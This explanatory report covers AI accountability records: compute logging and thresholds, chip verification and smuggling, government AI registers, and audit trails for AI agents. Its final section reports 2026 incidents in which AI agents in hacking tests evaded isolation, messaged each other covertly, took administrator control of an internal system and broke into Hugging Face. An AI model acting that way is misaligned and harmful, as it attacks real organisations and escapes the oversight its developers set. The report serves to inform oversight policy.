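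## What could logs of computing power reveal about AI training?

Many proposals for AI record-keeping start with computing power, or compute, because outsiders can count the chips that supply it. A regulator who doubts a developer's account of how it trained a model has little else to examine, since developers keep their code and data secret and the finished model is only a very large file. Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks. Only a few firms make these chips, running them uses a lot of electricity, and companies that rent them out bill for their use.

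Heim and colleagues add that new abilities and their risks are likely to appear first in models trained with a great deal of compute. A rule that applies only above a certain amount of compute also leaves students and small firms alone. But the amount can't be used to tell what a model is for. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that training a model to benefit society takes the same hardware as training one for crime.

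### How big is a training run?

A common rule of thumb for language models is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A parameter is a number in the model that training adjusts, and a token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. For each token, the chips use each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

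EU law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", roughly the potential for serious harm across society, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The table applies the formula to two models trained on the same text.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 400 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Estimated compute | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
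| EU threshold of 10²⁵ | Below | Above |
| Chip-hours (Nvidia H100) | 5.1 million | 29.4 million |
| Time on 20,000 chips | 11 days | 61 days |
| Most that those chip-hours could yield | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The chip-hours are calculated from Shavit's figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second for an H100 at full speed, and from Heim and colleagues' assumption that chips average 34% of full speed in practice because they spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. For the larger model, dividing 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations by 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second gives about 106 billion seconds of work for one chip, or 29.4 million hours.

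A cloud provider that knew only the chip-hours would calculate that the smaller model's developer had rented enough computing power to reach almost twice the EU threshold, although the developer had actually stayed well below it. The developer might also have used the chips to train several small models or to answer customers' questions. The provider can therefore use a billing log to rule out customers who rented too little to cross the threshold, but not to prove that any other customer crossed it.

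### Who could keep the log?

| Keeper | What the record can contain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Parameters, tokens, code, data and purpose | The developer has a stake in the figures |
| Cloud provider | Chips and hours rented, traffic between machines, sometimes how busy each chip was | No access to code or data |
| Data-centre operator | Electricity use over time | Other heavy computing can look similar |
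| The chip itself | Copies of parts of the model | Needs secure chips and inspectors |

Danish taxpayers hid almost none of the income that employers and banks also reported. Cloud providers could similarly give regulators an independent record of how much computing power an AI developer uses. Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find billing data very hard or impossible to alter. Some leading developers, however, own their data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that own them, as OpenAI had with Microsoft. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to in-house computing, but developers would then be reporting on themselves. An outside provider may also hesitate to report a customer that spends billions.

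A provider can look at patterns in the technical data to find out what a customer is doing. Large training runs keep thousands of chips steadily busy for weeks and exchange little data with the internet. Heim and colleagues cite software that sorted AI jobs by type with 95% accuracy, but warn that the researchers had generated most of the jobs themselves and that a 5% error rate may be too high. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs a year, including 20 training runs that must legally be reported. Software that was wrong 5% of the time would flag 19 of the 20, along with 499 jobs that don't need to be reported.

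Heim and colleagues therefore suggest looking only at customers with enough chips to train a very large model, asking them what they are running, and using the software to check their answers. If a customer's answer didn't match the software's results, the provider would question the customer before anyone told a regulator.

Electricity records are less precise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

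### Shavit's plan to check the chips

Shavit proposed collecting the evidence from the chips, which would let inspectors check much more than the amount of compute:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip pauses it and copies the part of the model in its memory. The software saves a hash of the copy where the owner can't change it.
2. The developer stores the copies, along with a transcript of the training run that includes the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
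3. Inspectors pick chips at random. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce the matching copy and transcript. Inspectors check that training the model as the transcript describes would have produced that copy.
5. If the transcript is genuine, inspectors can use it to determine how much compute the run used, what data went in and whether the developer broke any rules.

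Training with the same data and settings produces nearly the same model each time, and the plan relies on this. To pass off a forbidden run as a permitted one, a developer would have to invent a different training history that ended in the same millions or billions of numbers. Shavit thinks this would plausibly be very hard, but has not proved it.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a secret run left evidence on 2% of a company's chips, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* chips would be 0.98ⁿ. Inspectors would therefore need to check 114 chips for a 90% chance of finding evidence. If a smaller run left evidence on only 0.1% of the chips, they would need to check about 2,300 for the same chance.

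Shavit calculated that inspectors could catch a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP at a company with 100,000 H100s by checking 771 chips a year. Monitoring the whole world for runs of that size would take 232 inspectors, Shavit estimated, assuming a stock of 10 million chips faster than the H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had about 280 inspectors in 2021.

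These estimates assume that inspectors know where the chips are, so governments would have to track each one from the factory. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. Shavit also had no reliable way for a chip to detect whether it was training an AI model or simulating the climate. Until someone solves this, owners would need a way to exempt some chips from logging, and inspectors could verify only how the rest were used.

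The calculation also covers only runs at least twice the permitted size. Only copies of the model that the chip made after the run passed the limit prove a breach, so a run that stopped soon afterwards would leave little evidence.

### Newer designs, and what nobody has tested

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "secure gateway device", separate from the chips, that would tap a computing cluster's cables and record the traffic. Two countries that don't trust each other's chips could both check the recorded traffic later, without having to trust the chips' own software. The paper offers a schematic design and doesn't address chips that a country never declared.

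*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require a country to power down its chips if the treaty's technical body could not verify that they were being used only for permitted purposes. Inspectors would check that the chips stayed off. The rule would apply while technical problems with verification remained unsolved, which would give countries a strong reason to help develop better checks. But a failed check would have such serious consequences that inspectors would be under pressure to accept weak evidence.

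*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies methods for verifying and enforcing such agreements. It assesses whether the methods are technically feasible, but does not cover legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, or consumer graphics chips.

These works show that verification might be possible, but as designs and analyses they can't show how well it would work against a developer determined to cheat. In a sensible first test, one team would hide a large training run in a real data centre and another would try to find it. Researchers could then measure missed runs and false alarms.

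### The rules in December 2026

In the EU, developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The duty can arise before training starts, because developers have to reserve chips in advance and so know roughly how much compute they will use (PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*). Developers calculate the figure themselves and must state how they did so. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe one method based on the model's architecture and another based on the hardware.

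The United States came close to requiring reports from both developers and cloud providers. A 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for training runs. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed one rule requiring regular reports from developers and another requiring cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report those training powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before either proposal became final.

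A newer US rule on cloud computing is aimed at China. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence to export advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS is the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H100s.

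At 34% of full speed, 750 H100s would take about 15 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The American rule limits how fast a customer can compute, whereas the EU rule is based on the total amount of computation. A speed limit is easier to apply because a provider knows on the first day how many chips it has rented out. The American rule also combines the computing speed of linked data centres, so a customer can't avoid the limit by spreading its chips across them.

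### Checking where chips are

A compute log is of little use if nobody knows the chips exist. In the US, the proposed Chip Security Act would require exporters to verify that advanced chips have not gone to forbidden countries. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose from several verification methods, including "periodic" inspections. Rehman objects that owners could move incriminating equipment before an expected inspection. In early December, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defence budget law.

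The industry disagrees about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia had told him privately that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

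The leading method for locating a chip is to send it a signal, or ping, and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a thousandth of a second. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within five thousandths of a second, the chip is at most 750 km away, since the signal had to travel there and back. It could be in Malaysia but not in mainland China. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. The method's weak point is that a smuggler who copied the secret key a chip uses to sign its replies could have another computer in Malaysia answer for it.

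Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, reports that researchers at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared five kinds of location check. Only pings and physical inspections met their standards. Video and mail-in inspections, inventory software and satellite positioning were not secure enough. In more than ten million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions, since there was no field trial to draw on, and the researchers call the size of any deterrent effect unknowable.

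Inspections would still be useful for following up suspicious replies. The alleged use of dummy servers in a 2026 smuggling case suggests that inspectors would have to count the chips and check that they work.

### What chip smuggling suggests

Since 2022 the US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the results are the closest available evidence on how firms respond when a government tries to control compute. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

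The estimate is very uncertain because it starts from the dozen or so smuggling schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. The true total would be twice what they found if these schemes account for half of all smuggling, and ten times as much if they account for a tenth.

Customs records offer a separate check on estimates of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Smugglers may have hidden the servers from Malaysian customs but declared them honestly in China, where importing them was no problem. Countries' trade figures also often disagree for innocent reasons, such as differences in how they record the origin of goods, so the gap supports the estimates but doesn't prove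 them.

Chinese companies could also avoid the controls by renting chips abroad. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. The Singapore-based company Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent out to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. US authorities are investigating whether it also smuggled chips into China.

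Megaspeed's paperwork appeared to be in order. In October 2023, the US tightened its rules to block chip sales to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes how Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new Singaporean company three weeks later. Four days after the transfer, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider, and suppliers then shipped it chips without a licence. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed continued to get chips from Nvidia's other customers. In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He did not say how many chips Megaspeed had received.

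Like Britain's register of company owners, this record of sales listed names without revealing who was in control. It also covered only the first buyer, though the chips could then pass to several others. A compute log that relied on customers' declared identities could fail in the same way.

But the smuggling figures probably overstate how many developers would evade a duty to report. A Chinese company that obeys the export rules can't buy the chips, whereas a developer that has to report a training run can file the report and continue, so it has much less to gain from hiding the run. Smuggling is better evidence of what would happen if a government or treaty banned large training runs, because some developers would then have as much to gain from evasion as the smugglers' customers do.

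### Ways around a compute log

The simplest way for developers to adapt without breaking a rule is to train a slightly smaller model that stays below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Regulators could look for a shortage of models just above the threshold, as Ghanem and Zhang did for Chinese pollution readings, although there may be too few models of that size for a reliable test. Even a clear shortage would not show that anyone had lied, since a developer may prefer to spend less and avoid the paperwork.

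A developer could also divide its training among several cloud providers, so that none had a record of the whole run. Banks face a similar problem when customers split a large payment into small ones to avoid an automatic report. Heim and colleagues propose that providers report in a standard format so that regulators can add up the figures. They also propose that providers record computing speed, since a customer with an unusually fast cluster may deserve attention before the total is large. Software that recognises training is less accurate when the work is spread across providers.

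Moving abroad is harder to counter. A provider in a country with no reporting duty has no reason to send its logs to anyone, and Heim and colleagues say their plan's success depends on adoption by many countries. Money protected by bank secrecy moved to havens that had signed no treaty, which suggests that a few uncooperative countries could attract much of the business from customers who want to stay hidden. But large data centres are much harder to move than bank deposits, because they take years to build and need a great deal of electricity.

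The fourth way is to get a more capable model from less training. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP can do what once took 10²⁵, and it falls below the EU threshold. Developers can also let a model spend more time on each answer after training, or use a large model to train a smaller one. EU guidelines partly deal with this last method by counting the compute of the original model as well as the compute used to shrink it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A government could lower the threshold as methods improve, but the threshold would then cover more harmless models, and the government would need more inspectors.

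### Misconduct that leaves no trace in the log

A compute log could expose a developer that trained a very large model without reporting it, or that reported a much smaller run than it carried out. People worry more about other misconduct, such as training on stolen data, skipping a promised safety test or hiding a bad result, and a developer could do any of these while reporting its compute accurately. Heim and colleagues found that cloud providers can't check what data a customer used, or whether it ran a particular test, without access to the customer's code or data.

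Shavit's transcripts could reveal some of this if the unsolved problems can be solved. But they cover only training, and a stolen copy of a finished model can run on ordinary consumer chips that no inspector would visit. A small model can also do serious harm, for example by guiding a terrorist's drone, and any compute threshold high enough to exempt students and small firms would miss it.

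## What have registers of AI models and systems achieved so far?

The operator of a register can ask developers about things that a compute log leaves out, such as training data and safety tests, although the developers supply the answers themselves. Several governments already run AI registers. Most of these registers list AI systems, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, rather than the models behind them.

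### The case for registering models

McKernon and colleagues give four reasons for a national register of the most capable models. It would show governments what the models can do and help officials find the models that a given law covers. It would also supply facts for writing new rules and give civil servants a reason to learn about the technology.

A developer would enter the model's size, how it protects the model from theft and how it watches for problems after release, as well as details of training and testing. The developer would register the model before release and check the entry twice a year. Most of the entry would be confidential, but anyone could look up whether a model was registered.

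As an example, McKernon and colleagues suggest that a model should qualify if it meets any one of these conditions:

- Its training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- Its training data contained at least 10¹⁴ tokens.
- It uses at least 10¹² parameters at a time when running.
- Its training used at least 10²³ FLOP, and it was trained mainly on data from a dangerous field, such as biological weapons or hacking, or has shown that it makes work in that field easier.

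The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier compute example would exceed the EU's threshold but fall below the first three limits here. McKernon and colleagues set these limits to exclude every model released before 2024, and expected governments to keep revising them. To reduce paperwork, a developer could register similar models as one family. It would need a full new entry only when a version exceeded the family's largest or most capable member by, say, 20%.

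Companies would not have to register models that they use only internally. McKernon and colleagues accept that such a model could do harm, for example if someone stole it, but think that earlier registration would demand too much of governments and developers. They also advise against making the register a licence or a safety standard, so a developer that truthfully reported an alarming test result would have complied. The register could therefore deter developers only from omitting or falsifying entries, and other laws would have to deal with other misconduct.

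### New York City's hiring law

The best-studied disclosure law for AI took effect in New York City in July 2023. Employers that use software to screen job applicants must have it tested for bias every year by an independent auditor, post a summary of the results online and tell applicants about the software. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, for example, the "impact ratio" for women is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

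Few employers published anything. Soon after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black found audits from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports 19 audits in the first six months. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants.

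Nobody can tell from these counts how many employers broke the law. New York's law covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit online may be breaking the law, may not use such software, or may have concluded that its recruiters make the real decisions. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell these cases apart. New York also has no list of employers that use hiring software, so a computer can't find missing audits the way it can find overdue results from registered clinical trials.

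New York City relied mainly on complaints to find violations of its AI hiring law. Rejected applicants seldom know that software played a part, and the city had received no complaints by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Complaining was also difficult. When state auditors tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring software never reached the right department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

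The department checked what 32 companies had posted and found one problem, while the state auditors reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems. If all 17 were real, the department's chance of recognising a breach, d in the deterrence formula, was about 6%. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, so an employer that ignored the law for a year could in theory owe more than $500,000. DLA Piper mentions no fines in the two years that the auditors examined. The city has since agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, including asking companies to demonstrate their tools.

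The law may have had unintended effects on some employers. Columbia News Service reported that it had prompted wary employers to use hiring tools less, and that two of the 25 companies known to have posted audits had taken them down. If employers gave up tools that were less biased than their recruiters, applicants would be worse off. Nobody has measured whether hiring in New York became fairer.

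### Governments' lists of their own AI

Governments have also required their own departments to list the algorithms they use. Most of these lists have large gaps, even though they should be easier to complete because a government can give its departments orders.

Since February 2024, central government departments in Britain have had to publish a record of each significant algorithmic tool. The requirement is government policy rather than law, and departments face no fine for ignoring it. By January 2025 there were 33 records, according to a parliamentary committee. In an earlier survey by the National Audit Office, 37% of 87 public bodies said they were already using AI.

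In December 2024, the *Guardian* reported that a British tool for picking out suspicious benefit claims selected people of some ages and nationalities more often than others. The evidence came from an internal assessment that campaigners obtained through a freedom of information request, not from the register.

The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, after a scandal in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud with the help of an algorithm. Registration was voluntary. In 2024 the Dutch Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI and learned of 433 systems, only 5% of which were in the register. Some were still experiments, which partly excuses their absence. But the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems, and readers could not have learned this from the register.

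American federal agencies have had to publish inventories of their AI since a 2020 executive order. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of the inventories were complete. Agencies listed more than 1,700 uses the following year, but the increase could come from better reporting, more use of AI or both.

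A rising number of reported tools is weak evidence that a register is complete. New York City's agencies reported a record number of algorithmic tools in March 2026. A state audit later that year still criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026).

The American inventories have an advantage over the others because White House rules from 2025 require agencies to stop using a "high-impact" AI system, such as one that helps decide who gets benefits, if it lacks certain safeguards. Overseers could use an accurate inventory to find which systems to check. Without such a rule, an official who reads an entry about a badly tested system may have no power to act on it.

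### China's filing system

China has the strictest existing register. Since 2022, companies have had to file details of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion, along with a security self-assessment. McKernon and colleagues say companies must report within 10 days of launch. Since August 2023, companies have in practice had to complete the filing process before offering chatbots or other generative AI services to the public. The internet regulator had accepted 346 generative AI services by March 2025.

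Officials use these filings. A company must test its model on a large bank of questions, and a 2024 technical standard calls for the model to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer, many of which concern politics. According to the *Financial Times*, officials also question the models themselves. Companies that skip the process risk losing their customers. Apple removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store shortly before the 2023 rules took effect. In June 2025 the regulator announced that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in a campaign that targeted unfiled services, among other things.

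China's register has very probably changed what companies do, since Chinese chatbots avoid subjects that the rules forbid. But companies had reason to censor their models even without it, because Chinese law already punished them for spreading banned content. China's experience supports the view that a register works when it controls access to the market and officials check the product. It also shows that a government can use the same powers for censorship.

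### The EU's database and the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act treats systems as "high-risk" if they are used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, education or policing. Providers will have to enter these systems in a central database before selling them, and public authorities will have to register their use. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what providers must enter, including the system's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, and the countries where it is available. Public authorities must add a summary of how the system could affect people's rights. The European Commission's *Article 71* will make most entries public, but those on policing, migration and border control will be in a closed section.

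The database does not exist yet. The Commission plans to open it in the second half of 2027, according to *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026).

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved most duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028. Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

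Companies have nowhere to register their systems, and the amendments left it unclear when they must start. Henning points out that the amendments did not postpone the separate article that requires registration, which could mean that companies have had to register since August 2026. A company could reply that it has nothing to register until December 2027, when the rules defining a high-risk system start to apply.

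The EU also reduced what companies must disclose when they claim an exemption. A hiring tool is normally high-risk, but its provider may decide that it does only a minor task, such as sorting files, and poses no significant risk. The Commission wanted to stop requiring these providers to register. Industry largely welcomed the idea, while critics feared a loophole, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. Parliament and the member states kept the requirement but shortened the entry.

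| Entry for a system that claims an exemption | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, product name and purpose | Yes | Yes |
| Which exemption the provider relies on | Yes | Yes |
| Short summary of why it applies | Yes | No |
| Countries where the system is available | Yes | No |

The provider must still write down its reasons, but national authorities will have to request them separately, and journalists and rivals will see only that a company has claimed an exemption, not why. Even so, a list of companies that claim an exemption gives inspectors somewhere to start. That makes the EU's approach better than New York City's, where employers can decide that the law doesn't apply to them without telling anyone.

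Older systems may leave a larger gap. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market in December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore release a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it to private employers without registering it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the delay gives companies "an incentive to put things on the market" early, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*.

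Other critics think the original demands were too heavy and the EU should have reduced them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". More time will help if the standards are ready by the new deadline. By October 2026 only one standard had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

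### California and New York State

Two American states have passed laws for companies that build the most capable models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report on each new model when they release it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report violations.

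New York's RAISE Act, which creates the state's new register of developers, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Its main duties start in January 2027. It is too early to judge what either law has achieved.

Unlike most registers, SB 53 makes it illegal for a developer to break its published promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own plan required. OpenAI disputed this and said the plan's wording was ambiguous. The group could check the model against the plan because OpenAI had published the plan and a description of the model, as it had for earlier models without being legally required to. The law adds the possibility of a fine, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

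SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for the companies its main duties cover. For the smallest of them, it is 0.2% of revenue. McKernon and colleagues would instead set fines as a percentage of revenue, and cite the EU's data protection law, which allows up to 4%, or $20 million for the same company. SB 53 also gives developers a reason to promise less, since a vague plan is harder to break.

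### Are AI companies becoming more open?

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score leading AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and how people use their models. The average score on their Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in December 2025. In the latest edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

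For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports. On average, each company disclosed previously unpublished information on about 17 of the 100 points. This is good evidence that a request from a group that publishes scores can lead companies to disclose more, at least for a while.

The later fall in the average could have happened even if no company had become more secretive, because the researchers made the criteria tougher for 2025 and added companies that disclose little. The index also doesn't measure conduct, so a company that openly describes careless safety testing can score higher than a careful one that keeps its methods secret.

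### Entries, use and conduct

A register succeeds if it has many entries, officials or outsiders use them, and companies behave better as a result. People often call a register a success based on the first alone. The table compares the registers and disclosure laws on all three.

| | Entries filed | Information used | Conduct changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City hiring law | 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit | State auditors found problems the city had missed | Some employers stepped back; effect on bias unknown |
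| British records | 33 by January 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Dutch register | 5% of 433 AI systems in 2024 | Unknown | Unknown |
| US federal inventories | More than 1,700 uses in 2024 | Auditors found gaps | Unknown |
| Chinese filings | 346 generative AI services by March 2025 | Officials test the models | Very probably, but mainly towards censorship |
| EU database | Not open | Not yet | Not yet |
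| California's SB 53 | A handful of large developers | A watchdog group alleged one breach | Unknown |

Researchers and auditors have mostly measured the entries in AI registers. There are only a few examples of people using the registers, and in several of these the users were auditors checking the register itself. None of the studies compared misconduct with and without a register. The lack of evidence therefore doesn't show that AI registers have failed to change conduct, but a large effect is unlikely because several of them have few entries.

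Supporters can reply that these registers are young and that deterrence is not their main purpose. Of the four benefits that McKernon and colleagues expect, only one, help with enforcement, depends on catching violators. An official who wants to know which companies are training very large models, or whom to call in an emergency, can learn this from an honest entry even if nobody is ever fined. McKernon and colleagues also had a point when they wrote in 2024 that the existing registers asked for too little information to provide all four benefits.

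The reply is convincing for the EU and the two states, whose rules have hardly begun to operate. It is weaker for the American federal inventories, which agencies have had since 2020, and for New York City's hiring law, which is more than three years old. A register must also be reasonably complete to inform policy. In 2024, the Dutch national register lacked about 19 of every 20 AI systems that government organisations reported to the Court of Audit.

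## What can the logs of AI systems and agents establish?

An official can learn from a register that a bank uses a chatbot. To find out what advice the chatbot gave a customer last May, the official needs the log that the bank's software recorded at the time.

A detailed log includes the model version, the prompt and the output. The prompt is all the text the model receives, including standing instructions that the customer never sees. Many AI systems now work as agents, which use other software to carry out a task over many steps. Each use of that software, such as opening a web page or running a program, is a tool call. The log of an agent's run, often called a transcript, lists its tool calls and their results in order. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can store that text too.

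Software can record all this automatically. It can't record why a manager approved the chatbot's release unless the manager writes it down.

### From a complaint to a decision

Ojewale and colleagues propose recording technical events and human decisions in the same audit trail. It would include three types of decision: approvals, waivers (temporary or limited permission to skip a normal safeguard) and attestations, such as a statement that the training data were properly licensed. Each decision entry would name the person responsible and give their reasons and the limits of the decision.

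The log is append-only, so the software can add entries but not change old ones, and a hash chain links the entries. An auditor's program checks the chain, then filters the entries by model or date to build a timeline. The system can also record which entries each auditor viewed.

Suppose a self-employed customer complains in September that the bank's chatbot recommended an unsuitable mortgage in May. The trail might contain these entries, which are invented:

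| Date | Event | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Evaluation | Version 1.2 tested on questions from salaried customers |
| 10 February | Approval | Head of digital services approves a trial with salaried customers |
| 2 March | Waiver | Head of digital services allows release to all customers until 30 April, before tests for the self-employed are finished |
| 3 March | Release | Version 1.2 goes to all customers |
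| 14 May | Conversation | Version 1.2 answers the customer |

Investigators can work backwards from the conversation to find that the bank had not tested version 1.2 for self-employed customers, and that the waiver allowing its release to them had expired two weeks earlier. They also know whom to ask about both. But they can't conclude that the lack of testing caused the bad advice, because a tested version might have made the same mistake. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail shows the order of events but not their causes.

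They built a small working version to show that developers could add such a trail with few changes to their code. The log is a hash chain, so rewriting it can be detected only if an outsider holds the latest hash. They therefore suggest using an external timestamping service or a neutral record-keeper.

Knowing that the waiver would carry a name might have made the head of digital services more careful in March. Ojewale and colleagues did not test whether an audit trail changes anyone's behaviour, and they leave that question to future field experiments.

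### Privacy and the EU's logging rules

People tell chatbots about their debts, illnesses and divorces, so keeping a complete log puts their privacy at risk. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing details such as the time and model version rather than the conversation. By default, their software stores hashes of the question and answer instead of the text. If a bank's customer saved an exact copy of a chat, the bank can use the hashes to confirm that the copy is genuine. If nobody kept a copy, the bank can't recover the chatbot's recommendation from the hashes. The audit trail can therefore point to a fuller log with stricter access rules, but the bank then has to protect that second log.

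The EU's AI Act leaves open much of what logs must contain. Article 12 requires high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working. It specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database checked, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

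Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use the system. Other laws, including data protection law, can change this period, and banks follow the record-keeping rules for financial services. Providers must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years. If a job applicant begins to suspect a hiring tool after eight months, an official may therefore still be able to examine the tool's design, but the log of how it handled the application may be gone. Authorities can demand the logs but do not routinely receive them.

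Technical standards are supposed to specify the details, and standards bodies have been working on one for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970. The EU postponed most duties for high-risk systems, including the logging duties, partly because the AI Act's standards were delayed.

These articles would not require a developer to log its tests of an unreleased model, even though the most serious known incidents of 2026 happened during tests. The Act separately requires developers of models with systemic risk to document and report serious incidents, but it doesn't specify what logs they must keep to do this.

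### How the 2026 incidents came to light

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that AI agents had targeted real organisations or people while working on hacking exercises.

| Who ran the test | What led to the discovery | From first known attack to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A security alert, then a match with the victim's records | 9 days |
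| Anthropic | OpenAI's announcement, which prompted a search of old transcripts | About three months |
| AISI | A general alert about network traffic | 3 days |

OpenAI had meant to keep its agents off the internet and isolated from one another. The agents got round both restrictions, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several earlier warnings. In late May, a team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led security staff to a test in which agents were again exchanging messages, but the staff decided the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI closed the gaps it knew about and resumed the tests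 two days later.

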